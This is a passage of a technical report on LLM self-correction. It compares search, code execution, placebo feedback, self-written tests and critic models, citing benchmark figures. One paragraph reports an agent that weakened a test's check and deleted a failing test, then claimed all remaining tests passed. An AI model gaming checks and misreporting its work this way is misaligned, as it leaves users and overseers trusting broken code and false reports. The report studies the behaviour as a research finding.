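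Their definition replaces the unlimited reasoner with one that can use only a certain set *V* of prediction rules. A prediction that gave the true outcome probability *p* costs −log *p*, and *H*_V(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average cost the reasoner can reach when it predicts *Y* from *X* with a rule in *V*. The *usable information* in *X* about *Y* is the saving compared with predicting *Y* without *X*:

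*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y* | *X*).

If *V* contains every possible rule, this is the same as Shannon's measure. Otherwise, processing can increase usable information, although it can never increase Shannon information.

Xu and colleagues do not discuss self-correction, and applying their idea to it is this report's own reasoning. What matters for a model that already has the task and its answer is how much the feedback adds to them:

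*H*_V(*C* | *x*, *y*) − *H*_V(*C* | *x*, *y*, *F*).

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional measure of this kind to quantify what one variable adds beyond another. If 90% of a model's programs are correct and it can't tell which, its uncertainty is 0.47 bits per program. A test run that shows whether a program is correct removes all of that uncertainty, even though it adds no Shannon information.

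Retrieval is different because the question and the proposed answer may not determine whether the answer is right. For a question about last week's election, that depends on what happened. If the fact is in neither the question nor the model's weights, a search can add information even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. If the fact is in the weights but the model fails to recall it, the search helps with recall as a calculator helps with arithmetic. A user's clarification can also add Shannon information when the request allowed more than one correct answer.

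Feedback can be external without adding Shannon information. A test that required it would count searches for recent news as external, but not calculators. It would also exclude the answer key to an arithmetic problem, because the key follows from the problem, yet Huang and colleagues and Kamoi and colleagues rightly treat it as outside help. Usable information doesn't give a fixed boundary. As a model gets better at checking programs, *H*_V(*C* | *x*, *y*) shrinks, and the same interpreter output can add less.

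### CRITIC with and without its tools

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested how much tools help by removing them. The question-answering tests used 500 questions from each of three datasets. The model first reasoned to an answer from memory. It then wrote search queries, read short extracts from the resulting web pages, criticised its answer and revised it, for at most three rounds. In the version without search, the prompts stayed the same but the model had to write the evidence itself.

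The scores below are averages over the three datasets. They range from 0 to 100 and measure how well the words of an answer match those of the reference answer.

| Method | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 62.1 | 59.7 |
| Majority vote over ten answers | 64.6 | 60.2 |
| Correction without search | 64.4 | 59.7 |
| Correction with search | 69.8 | 65.3 |

Without search, correction did no better than a majority vote. With it, ChatGPT gained 7.7 points and text-davinci-003 gained 5.6.

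Search seems to have been more useful after the model had drafted an answer than before, at least for ChatGPT and this way of searching. The first answers were written without search, but Gou and colleagues also ran ReAct, which searches while working out an answer. ChatGPT scored only 61.6 with ReAct, and correcting those answers with search raised the score to 68.0.

Search-based correction also beat resampling when both could use the correct answer to decide what to keep. The gain in exact match was 3.3 points with ChatGPT and 4.5 with text-davinci-003. The retrieved evidence therefore helped beyond the extra attempts and access to the correct answer. RCI lacks this comparison.

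The interpreter mattered less than search. On three sets of mathematics problems, which the models solved by writing short Python programs, ChatGPT gained 7.0 points on average with the interpreter's output and 5.5 without it. For text-davinci-003, the gains were 7.3 and 5.1. This fits the distinction between the kinds of help, because a model can do part of an interpreter's work by rereading its program, but rereading can't supply a fact it never learned. This is only rough evidence, though, because most of the gain with and without the interpreter came from one dataset, TabMWP, whose problems include tables, and the search experiments used different tasks and a different measure.

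A third experiment is harder to interpret because Perspective API, a program that scores toxicity, provided both the feedback and the final grades. The models continued pieces of text that might lead to offensive language. They then revised their continuations using feedback on which kind of toxicity scored highest, and stopped revising once the score fell below 10%. The share of prompts for which ChatGPT wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 19.2% to 4.0% with this feedback, but rose to 22.3% without it. The feedback is realistic, since a user could run the same program. The result shows that ChatGPT could lower its score when given feedback from the program that graded it, but is weaker evidence that people would find the text less offensive.

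### RARR and the limits of looking things up

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) had already used search to revise finished text. PaLM, a Google language model, wrote questions about a passage, and a search for each question returned the most relevant extract from the web. PaLM compared the extract with the passage and edited the passage only if they disagreed. Human annotators judged how many sentences the evidence fully supported and whether the revision kept the original intent.

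| Passages | Supported before | Supported after | Intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| PaLM's reasoning on yes-or-no questions | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Conversational replies by LaMDA, another Google model | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |

Gao and colleagues stress that a claim can be false even when a source supports it. In one example, a passage correctly said that a television series had aired on NBC. The search found a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and the revision replaced NBC with MeTV. When they measured accuracy directly, they found that revision improved the answers to factual questions by roughly 5% but slightly lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no questions.

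If a model searches using its own wording, it can find a source that repeats its mistake. In one example, a passage claimed that California produces the most peaches in the United States. Searching for that sentence returned an article that repeated the claim, while a neutral question about which state produces the most returned a newer article that named South Carolina.

In another example, retrieval worked but the model's reasoning failed. The original passage said that Homer Simpson has five fingers, so he needs only one hand to count to five. A search found that he has four, and the model corrected the number, but the revised passage still said that he could count to five on one hand.

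These numbers are dated, since they come from models from 2022 and early 2023. Newer models know more and reason better, so how much they need to search and how they use the results have probably changed.

### What execution adds in Self-Debug

Running code gives a cleaner test of computation, because the researcher can put the whole specification into the first prompt. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) did this with TransCoder, a set of 560 C++ functions to translate into Python. The first prompt contained the original function and all ten tests the translation had to pass, so by the argument above, running them could add no Shannon information about whether the translation was correct.

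Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback:

- *Simple* feedback only states whether the program is right or wrong.
- *Unit-test* feedback also includes the results of the failed tests.
- *Explanation* has the model describe its code line by line, as programmers sometimes do aloud to a rubber duck.
- *Trace* has the model write out what the program would do at each step. Despite its name, this trace comes from the model and not from an actual run.

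They also tested versions in which the model had to judge the program without running it. MBPP, their other Python benchmark, has three tests per problem, and the model saw one of them. GPT-4 started at 77.3% on TransCoder and 72.8% on MBPP.

| Feedback to GPT-4 | TransCoder, tests run | TransCoder, not run | MBPP, test run | MBPP, not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80.9% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 76.0% |
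| Unit-test results | 88.8% | – | 80.6% | – |
| Explanation (plus test results if run) | 90.4% | 78.0% | 80.4% | 76.0% |
| Trace (plus test results if run) | 89.5% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 76.4% |

Self-correction raised GPT-4's score on TransCoder by up to 13.1 points when the tests were run, but by at most 1.1 when they were not. Without running the tests, GPT-4 had all the information it needed to predict their results but couldn't use it well, which illustrates the gap between Shannon information and usable information. Telling it only whether the code passed accounted for just 3.6 of the 13.1 points, so the details of the test results seem to have mattered too.

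Not every model followed this pattern. Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for code, rose from 80.4% to 89.3% on TransCoder with the verdict alone, and unit-test results added only 2.3 points. Without code execution, simple feedback lowered its score on MBPP from 61.4% to 57.6%.

Chen and colleagues did not compare the test results with uninformative text in the same format. They also did not let resampling use the same tests to decide when to stop in these comparisons. On Spider, a set of database queries without tests, they found that one debugged query from Codex was as accurate as a vote among 16 samples. The model still used a tool on Spider, since it saw part of the table that its query returned.

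### A placebo for error messages

A retry prompt can help because of the facts in it, or because it gives the model another attempt with different text. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used a placebo to separate these effects. The experiment tested three small code models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) on tasks from two sets of short Python problems. It covered 290 task-model pairs in which all eight of the model's earlier programs had failed the public tests.

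Each pair got four new attempts with each of five prompts. The executed facts were up to six public tests that the model's best program so far had failed, with their inputs and expected outputs. The placebo replaced them with the same number of generic statements about requirements. A task counted as solved if at least one program passed both the public tests and a hidden set.

| Retry prompt | Solved, out of 290 |
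|---|---|
| Original task only (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed code and executed facts | 26 |
| Executed facts only | 15 |
| Failed code and placebo statements | 11 |
| Failed code only | 8 |

With the same failed code in the prompt, the models solved 22 tasks with the facts but not with the placebo, and 7 with the placebo but not with the facts. The net advantage of 15 tasks is statistically significant and suggests that the content of the facts mattered. But the facts only made up for the damage done by showing the failed code. Compared with blind resampling, the models gained 20 tasks and lost 20 when shown the code and the facts.

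The tie is more striking because the facts included both computation and expected outputs, which told the model what the program should do. The blind prompt had none of these details. Still, the tie doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. A later analysis found that the difference could plausibly be up to 4.4 percentage points in either direction.

The interpreter is still needed despite the tie, because every condition, including blind resampling, relied on the tests to recognise a success. Without tests, a user would have no way to know which of the four blind attempts to keep. The tie casts doubt only on the value of putting the results into the next prompt.

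The prompts with failed code also told the model that its solution had failed and asked for a different one. İşcan therefore ran a sixth prompt with that instruction but no code, and the model solved 23 tasks. The code, or the much longer prompt it required, seems to have caused most of the harm. This departs from an assumption in Xu and colleagues' theory that a reasoner can ignore unhelpful input. Under that assumption, extra information never hurts on average, although *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can hurt in a single case.

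This study is a poor basis for generalising because it has one author, tests models that are tiny by current standards, and covers only tasks those models had already failed eight times. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, the placebo beat the facts by two tasks. İşcan also noticed afterwards that, among tasks where an earlier program had come fairly close to passing, code with facts beat resampling by 10. But in follow-up tests on such cases, the most promising kinds of feedback only tied with their placebos.

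### Similar tests on larger models

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a comparable experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder models of up to 7 billion parameters. The experiment used all 378 tasks in MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and allowed up to eight retries after a failure.

| Retry prompt | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
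| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus a written diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Giving models the test output as well as the bare notice added between 0 and 2.6 points, and none of these differences was significant. This conflicts with İşcan's finding that facts helped when the failed code was present. The choice of tasks may explain the conflict, since Verma included every task that failed once and İşcan included only those that had failed eight times. In both experiments, the smallest models did no better when they could see their failed programs than when they started afresh.

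Verma attributes this to *anchoring*. When the models were shown their own program, they wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. The penalty was smaller for models whose first attempts were better, and at 7 billion parameters the remaining differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The baseline also matters, since for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, repair with test output scored 12.2 points higher than no retry but 6.1 points lower than blind resampling.

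In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and had each one revise the same set of faulty programs once. Each condition had 135 attempts, five for each of 27 tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model repaired 113 programs with a report of the failed tests, 105 with neutral text of the same length and 97 with no report. Under the same three conditions, the 14-billion-parameter model repaired 120, 119 and 126, respectively. No difference in repairs was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

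A report could do harm if it described an earlier version of the program. When the larger model started from correct programs, it broke 34 of 135 after reading an outdated failure report, but only 4 after reading a current report. In one case, an outdated report led the smaller model to change a correct cipher shift of 4 back to the faulty 12 in all five runs. The inputs and expected outputs in that report were correct, and its only error was the claim that the current program failed on them.

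The content of feedback may not matter much outside ordinary programming either. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studied models that write control code for robots. The recovery rate was 0.8 percentage points lower when feedback named the actual type of failure than when it named a different type, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

Results for stronger models are more favourable to repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair from error messages with five independent samples on HumanEval. Repair matched or beat resampling for three stronger models but not for one with 8 billion parameters. It also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). The study had no placebo, so the gain may not come from the content of the error messages. The two methods also used different amounts of randomness.

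Lin and colleagues found that banning agents from running code barely changed their success on real software, even though GPT-4 had gained so much from execution in 2023. Part of the reason may be that the study tested much stronger models, which often need no correction. These agents finished 54% to 66% of the bugs with a single edit. Of the patches that failed the official tests, 81% to 100% had passed the checks the agents chose to run. Running the code did not reveal those mistakes because the agents' checks left out something the project's own tests required. By contrast, only 11% of the failed patches from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a weaker open model, had passed its own checks, so it usually had evidence of a fault but couldn't repair it.

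## Tests the model writes for itself

In Lin and colleagues' study, the agents' own checks, unlike the projects' official tests, relied on the agents' judgement of what the code should do. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a test needs a judgement about the output as well as an input. Software engineers call the difficulty of supplying that judgement the *test oracle problem*, and a model that writes its own tests has to supply the judgement itself.

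### The parts of a test

Suppose the model that wrote the faulty median function also writes the test `assert median([1, 3, 2, 5]) == 2.5`. The model supplies the input and the expected output, and the interpreter supplies the actual output, 3. The test fails, which shows only that the program and the test disagree. A correct function would also have failed the test if the model had wrongly expected 3.

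The four definitions divide these parts differently:

| Part of the test | First view: from outside the model? | Second view: new at the correction step? | Third view: reliable? | Fourth view: from outside the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | No | No | Usually | No |
| Expected output | No | No | Often not | No |
| Actual output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pass or fail | Partly | Yes | Often not | No |

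On the first view, only the interpreter's contribution is external. On the second, the model could have written the input and the expected output before it wrote the program, so only the result of the run is new, and the comparison with the first answer is fair. On the third, the actual output counts as external, but a verdict that depends on a doubtful expected value does not. On the fourth, nothing is external, because the agent includes both the model and the interpreter.

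*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a function that shifts the digits of a number to the right by a given number of places, moving digits from the end to the front. If the shift is larger than the number of digits, the function should reverse them instead, so the right answer for 12345 and a shift of 6 is 54321. The program returns this, but the model's test expects 51234, so a correct output counts as a failure. The program does contain a mistake, because it also reverses the digits when the shift is exactly 5, but a test with a shift of 6 can't reveal it.

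Reflexion was an early loop of this kind. Shinn and colleagues reported that it improved results on HumanEval by as much as 11%, using feedback from tests the model had written. But according to Chen, Tao and colleagues, the loop used the benchmark's hidden tests to decide when to start a repair. It therefore relied on an oracle label, and the gain doesn't show how well the loop works when a model has only its own tests.

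### The same interpreter with different expected values

Chen, Tao and colleagues removed the hidden tests from the loop. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B each wrote a program and ten tests from the problem description, and an interpreter ran the program on the tests. If any test failed, the model revised its program, for at most two rounds. The first prompt already contained all the task information in the repair prompts, so the correction step had no advantage from better instructions.

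The model received one of three kinds of feedback. The first was only the verdict that its program was wrong. The second added the failed test's input, expected output and actual output. The third showed how the program's variables changed during a run, but gave neither the expected output nor a verdict. For comparison, some loops used the benchmark's tests. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval's 164 problems solved after two rounds.

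| Model | First program | Benchmark's tests, details | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, details | Own inputs, variables only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 95.1 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 93.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 | 97.6 | 93.3 | 87.2 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 | 84.8 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0 | 87.2 | 84.1 | 83.5 | 86.6 |

All four models improved with the benchmark's tests and got worse with their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended 10.4 points, or 17 problems, lower with its own tests than with the benchmark's. It had an interpreter and the same form of feedback in both loops, so running code can't explain the difference. The benchmark's tests also gave it the programs' expected outputs and kept it from revising programs that passed.

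Including details of the failed test in the feedback, rather than only a verdict, made results worse for three of the four models, although details had helped in most cases when the tests were right. When a test's expected output is wrong, a model that revises its program to produce that output breaks the program. Given only a verdict, the model has to find a fault for itself, and may leave the program alone if it finds none.

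GPT-4o did better on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. Given only pass-or-fail results from its own tests, it went from solving 46.0% of 450 problems to 49.3% after the first round and 49.1% by the end. Nearly all of the gain came from medium-difficulty problems, where its score rose from 33.1% to 40.0%. None of the other three models improved overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 55.8% to 49.3% with detailed feedback.

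### Why most alarms can be false

In GPT-4o's tests for HumanEval, about 97.6% of the inputs were valid and 89.8% of the expected outputs were right. But the loop accepts a program only if it passes all ten tests, and only 59% of the test suites had no wrong expected outputs. If the errors had been spread evenly, 34% of the suites would have had none (0.898 to the tenth power), so the errors must have clustered on certain problems.

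A correct program fails whenever its suite contains a wrong expected output. Suppose 92 of 100 programs are correct, as GPT-4o's roughly were, and that faulty suites fall on correct and incorrect programs alike. Then

- correct programs reported as failing: 92 × 0.41 ≈ 38;
- wrong programs reported as failing: at most 8.

At least 38 of the 46 alarms, or 83%, would be false. More generally, let *a* be the share of programs that are correct and *q* the share of suites without errors. False alarms outnumber true ones if *a*(1 − *q*) is greater than 1 − *a*, and therefore if

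*a* > 1 / (2 − *q*).

When *q* is 0.59, this happens once a model gets more than 71% of its programs right. A model that gets better at programming but not at writing tests will eventually pass that threshold.

The measured figures are close to this estimate. Judged by HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, 33.5% of GPT-4o's programs were correct but failed its own tests, while 9.8% were wrong and failed. Another 2.4% were wrong and passed. If the model repairs a share *r* of the wrong programs that fail and breaks a share *h* of the correct ones, then

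net gain in percentage points = 9.8*r* − 33.5*h*.

It would lose accuracy if it repaired half of the wrong programs but broke more than 15% of the correct ones. After one round with details, GPT-4o's score on HumanEval+ dropped from 87.8% to 84.1%.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's tests were much worse, rejecting about 70% of its correct programs. But more than half of its programs were wrong, so 51.8% of all programs were wrong and failed the tests, while 32.4% were correct and failed. On easy problems, 8.8% of programs were wrong and failed, while 56.6% were correct and failed. On medium problems, the figures were 64.6% and 28.0%. This fits GPT-4o's gain on the medium problems and suggests that self-written tests help most where the model's first programs are often wrong.

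Newer models still raise many false alarms. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, tested GPT-5.2 on 182 LiveCodeBench problems. In a loop that used its own tests, the model criticised code that was already correct on an average of 104.6 problems and scored below its first answers. In a loop where it judged its code without such tests, it criticised correct code on 113.2 problems, but its accuracy rose from 62.7% to 69.9%. A false alarm does no harm if the model keeps its program or changes it without breaking it.

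Dong and colleagues' own method reduced the number of problems with false alarms to 14.0 and raised accuracy to 72.8%. The model writes ten slow but simple programs for the same problem, and an interpreter runs them on hundreds of random inputs. A statistical procedure then estimates each program's reliability from the pattern of agreement among their outputs. If the best program scores at least 0.95, its outputs become the expected values. Otherwise, the loop uses only the example tests that came with the problem. The expected values come from running code instead of from the model's prediction, though the model also wrote that code. About 11% of the GPT-5.2 programs that passed the threshold were still wrong.

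In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four recent models wrote test suites from a specification, and the suites accepted a correct human implementation in only 30% to 56% of cases. Fable 5's suites did best, at 56%, but they rejected only 13% of the wrong implementations that Fable 5 had written. They therefore rejected correct human code more often than the model's own faulty code. The 13% figure comes from only seven software projects, and some of the human code may have failed because the specification left a choice open. Still, the result suggests that a model can make the same mistakes in its tests as in its programs.

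### Observing a program without judging it

The last column of the HumanEval table gives the results when the model isn't shown the expected output. Chen, Tao and colleagues divided each program into blocks, ran it on an input the model had chosen, and showed the model the variables before and after each block. The model then had to decide whether the program was right. In the digit-shifting example, it would see the program return 54321 for a shift of 6, but it wouldn't see the correct answer, 51234.

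This feedback did better than detailed test results for all four models. Averaged over the three problem sets, its advantage after two rounds ranged from 1.7 points for GPT-4o to 5.3 for Llama 3 70B. Compared with the first programs, however, GPT-4o improved by only 1.6 points and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B by 0.9, while the other two models did slightly worse. There was no resampling baseline, so some of the gains may also come from the extra attempts.

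The experiment separates the computation in a test from the model's beliefs about the right answer. Withholding the expected output lets the model judge the result after seeing it, but the model still decides whether something is wrong, as it does in intrinsic self-correction.

### How coding agents use their own tests

Coding agents also seem to prefer observing. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. The models worked through a command line, and their prompt recommended testing edge cases but let them decide how.

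The models differed far more in how often they wrote tests than in how many tasks they solved. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files in 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% but solved only 63.4%. The models also differ in many other ways, so these comparisons can't show whether the tests helped. To find out, Chen, Peng and colleagues changed the prompts for four models.

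| Model | Change to the prompt | Solved before, out of 500 | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it solved 27 new tasks but no longer solved 27 others. Discouraging tests in the prompt reduced the amount of text read per task by 49% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 33% for DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner.

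The tests may still have been useful. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi K2 Thinking. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests or try out a line of code without saving it in a file, so the experiment measures only the value of new test files.

The contents of those files fit the distinction between observing and judging. On the tasks it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value from the run and 5 assertions, which compare a value with a stated condition. The other four models that wrote enough files to compare also printed more than they asserted. Most of the printed values were results, intermediate values or parts of objects. With `print(median([1, 3, 2, 5]))`, an agent learns that its function returns 3 and can then decide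 whether that is right. Some files also printed the expected value next to the actual one, so some prints did involve a prior judgement. The study does not show that printing made agents more successful.

### Training models to write better tests

A useful test needs an input that exposes a fault and a correct expected output, but the unusual inputs that expose faults also tend to have answers that are hard to predict. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, using 170 faulty programs that already passed at least half of their benchmark tests. When Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote tests from the task description alone, 26% of its inputs exposed the fault and 57% of its expected outputs were right. When it saw the faulty program and tried to break it, the figures were 40% and 41%. Either way, only 14% to 15% of its tests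 met both conditions.

The UTGen training method starts from programs that are very likely correct. A model introduces a fault into each program and proposes inputs, and an interpreter runs both versions to find the inputs that give different outputs. The correct version supplies the expected output, and the model learns to produce such tests along with its reasoning. After training, 20% of the 7-billion-parameter model's tests both exposed a fault and gave the correct expected output. A larger Qwen model reached 35%, slightly above the 33% GPT-4o reached without this training.

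Since most tests were still flawed, Prasad and colleagues also built a more cautious loop, UTDebug. For each input, the model predicts the output eight times, and the loop keeps the most common prediction only if it wins more than half the votes. The loop keeps a revision only if the new program passes more of the generated tests than the old one. With UTGen's tests, the smaller Qwen model repaired 37.5% of a broader set of 325 faulty programs. It repaired 26.2% without the vote and 34.4% without the rule for keeping revisions.

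Every program in these experiments was faulty at the start. A false alarm could waste an attempt or spoil an earlier repair, but it couldn't damage a correct first answer. The results therefore show that better tests help with repair, but provide little evidence about the false alarms that caused most of the harm on HumanEval.

### Keeping the tests apart from the code

If a model doesn't account for empty lists, it may write code that fails on them and tests that don't include them. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) uses the term *error propagation* for when faulty code in the model's context leads to tests with the same fault. The code then passes the tests, and the self-correction loop stops on a wrong answer.

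An agent that can edit its tests can make them pass without fixing the code. In the case study *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent replaced a check that a value equalled 5 with one that accepted almost any value. In another task, it deleted a test it couldn't get to pass and then reported that all the remaining tests had passed.

In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent both problems by having separate agents write the test and repair the code. The first agent writes a test from the bug report and the original code, without seeing any attempted repair. A program checks that the test fails on the original code, then freezes the test. The second agent can revise its repair up to five times but can't change the test. If it judges the test to be wrong, it may submit a patch that fails the test.

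A test written from a bug report can be checked against the original code, which someone has already found to be faulty. If the test passes on that code, it has missed the bug. A model writing a new function has no faulty program to try its tests on. A test that fails on the original code may still expect the wrong behaviour, so Tao, Peng and colleagues also measured how many tests failed before the project's actual fix and passed after it. The agents used Qwen-3.5-35B, with and without further training for each job, on SWE-bench Verified.

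| Who wrote the tests | Tests that passed this measure | Solved, untrained repair agent | Solved, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Separating test writing from repair was not enough to raise the score. The untrained model's tests lowered it, even though the model wrote them independently and the repair agent couldn't alter them. With better tests, the score rose. GPT-5.6 Sol also improved from 81.5% to 85.7% when it used tests it had written in this way. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose problems usually involve more changes in behaviour, it gained only 0.7 points from its own tests, compared with 11.8 from the benchmark's tests. A single generated test may cover too little of what those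 problems require.

These gains required extra computation for writing tests and revising patches, and the experiment has no resampling baseline with the same budget. But resampling alone wouldn't explain why one set of tests lowered the same repair agent's score and another raised it.

Tao, Peng and colleagues use "independent" to mean that the agents work in separate contexts and have different permissions. Both can still misread a bug report in the same way. The trained agents began as the same model but ended with different weights. Huang and colleagues tie internal feedback to a model's own parameters, so by their description the tests come from another model. However, both agents started with the same knowledge and may still make many of the same mistakes.

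## Critic models, copies of the same model, and whose words they appear to be

Many critics, like Tao, Peng and colleagues' trained test writer, are neither clearly the model that answered nor something else. The table lists them by their distance from that model, nearest first.

| Critic | First view: from outside the model? | Second view: type of correction |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in the same conversation | No | Intrinsic |
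| The same model in a new conversation | No, if "the model" means the weights | Intrinsic |
| Several copies of the model in a debate | No, if "the model" means the weights | Intrinsic, if the copies count as one model |
| The same base model, trained separately as a critic | Yes, since the weights differ | Cross-model |
| A different model of similar strength | Yes | Cross-model |
| A stronger model | Yes | Cross-model, with help that Kamoi and colleagues list as oracle information |

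On the third view, no point in this order separates internal critics from external ones, because a distant critic can be less reliable than a near one. On the fourth view, all six critics are internal if they are part of the system that people use.

This order is debatable. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes between a model checking its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. It puts the base version of Llama 3 and the version with further training in different families. By that rule, a critic trained from the same base model can count as a member of a different family, just as one from another company would.

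### The same mistake in the user's turn

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labeled as coming from the user, the model or sometimes a tool. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether this label affects correction. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's own turn already contains "The answer is 3." The model can continue from there or stop. In the other, the same sentence follows the question in the user's turn, and the model starts a new reply.

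The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted reasoning error, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. Tsui measured how often a model reached the right answer despite the error, and defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

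A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn but only 20% in its own has a blind spot of 75%. If accuracy in the user condition is zero, the blind spot is also zero. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training for long reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own.

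Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives the 14 models' average accuracy.

| Questions | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" | Error in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

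"Wait" contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. Tsui attributes their failure to training data. Words such as "wait" and "however" are rare in the example answers that developers use to train ordinary chat models, but common in the output of reasoning models, which had small or negative blind spots.

The two conditions differ in more than the label, because the model continues an unfinished turn in one and begins a new turn in the other. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the label's effect from that of the turn structure. The design also doesn't test a full correction loop, in which somebody asks the model to look at its answer again.

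The effect is much smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. Tsui took errors that three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's turn. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Leaving the olympiad-level problems out of one of the two collections raised the figures only to between 10.5% and 12.5%. A planted error is often one the model would not have made, so it has the knowledge to fix it. Its own errors more often come from something it can't do, and presenting them as the user's doesn't change that. The few successes may also be partly due to luck on a fresh attempt.

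Feedback can therefore look external to the model while containing nothing new. If a program copies a model's answer into a user message, the label changes but the words are still the model's. None of the four definitions should count that as outside help, as long as "source" means where the content came from rather than how it is labeled. Labels also complicate experiments with real critics, because a critic's comment usually reaches the model in a user message, whereas a self-critique may be in the model's own turn. The two can then differ in label as well as content. A fair control would present the model's own critique in the same position and with the same label as the other critic's.

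### Naming an error and fixing the answer

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tried to isolate the label's effect more carefully. They planted a false statement in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept only the problems on which the model did not correct it. They then repeated the statement word for word as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory, and told the model to audit its reasoning. In the baseline, the model got the same instruction without the repeated statement.

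The experiments covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In ten of them, at least one new label significantly raised the share of replies that explicitly called the statement wrong, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's share on arithmetic rose from 53% to 93% when the statement appeared as a user message. For Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the statement inside the model's own reasoning added only about 7 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the effect.

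The accuracy of the final answers changed much less, and no difference was statistically significant, although with so few problems the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Even in the baseline, models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false statement. The small change in accuracy seems to conflict with Tsui's results, which showed large gaps in final answers, possibly because Chen, Su and colleagues always told the model to audit its reasoning and Tsui did not. When a model is told to check its reasoning, the label may affect whether it reports a mistake more than whether it avoids one.

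### Reviewing in a new conversation

A new conversation removes the model's earlier reasoning as well as the label on its answer. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether this helps a model find mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each text, for 150 in total. One error made a function that counted business days treat Saturday as a working day.

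Claude reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions. A program matched Claude's findings to the planted errors. Precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two.

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
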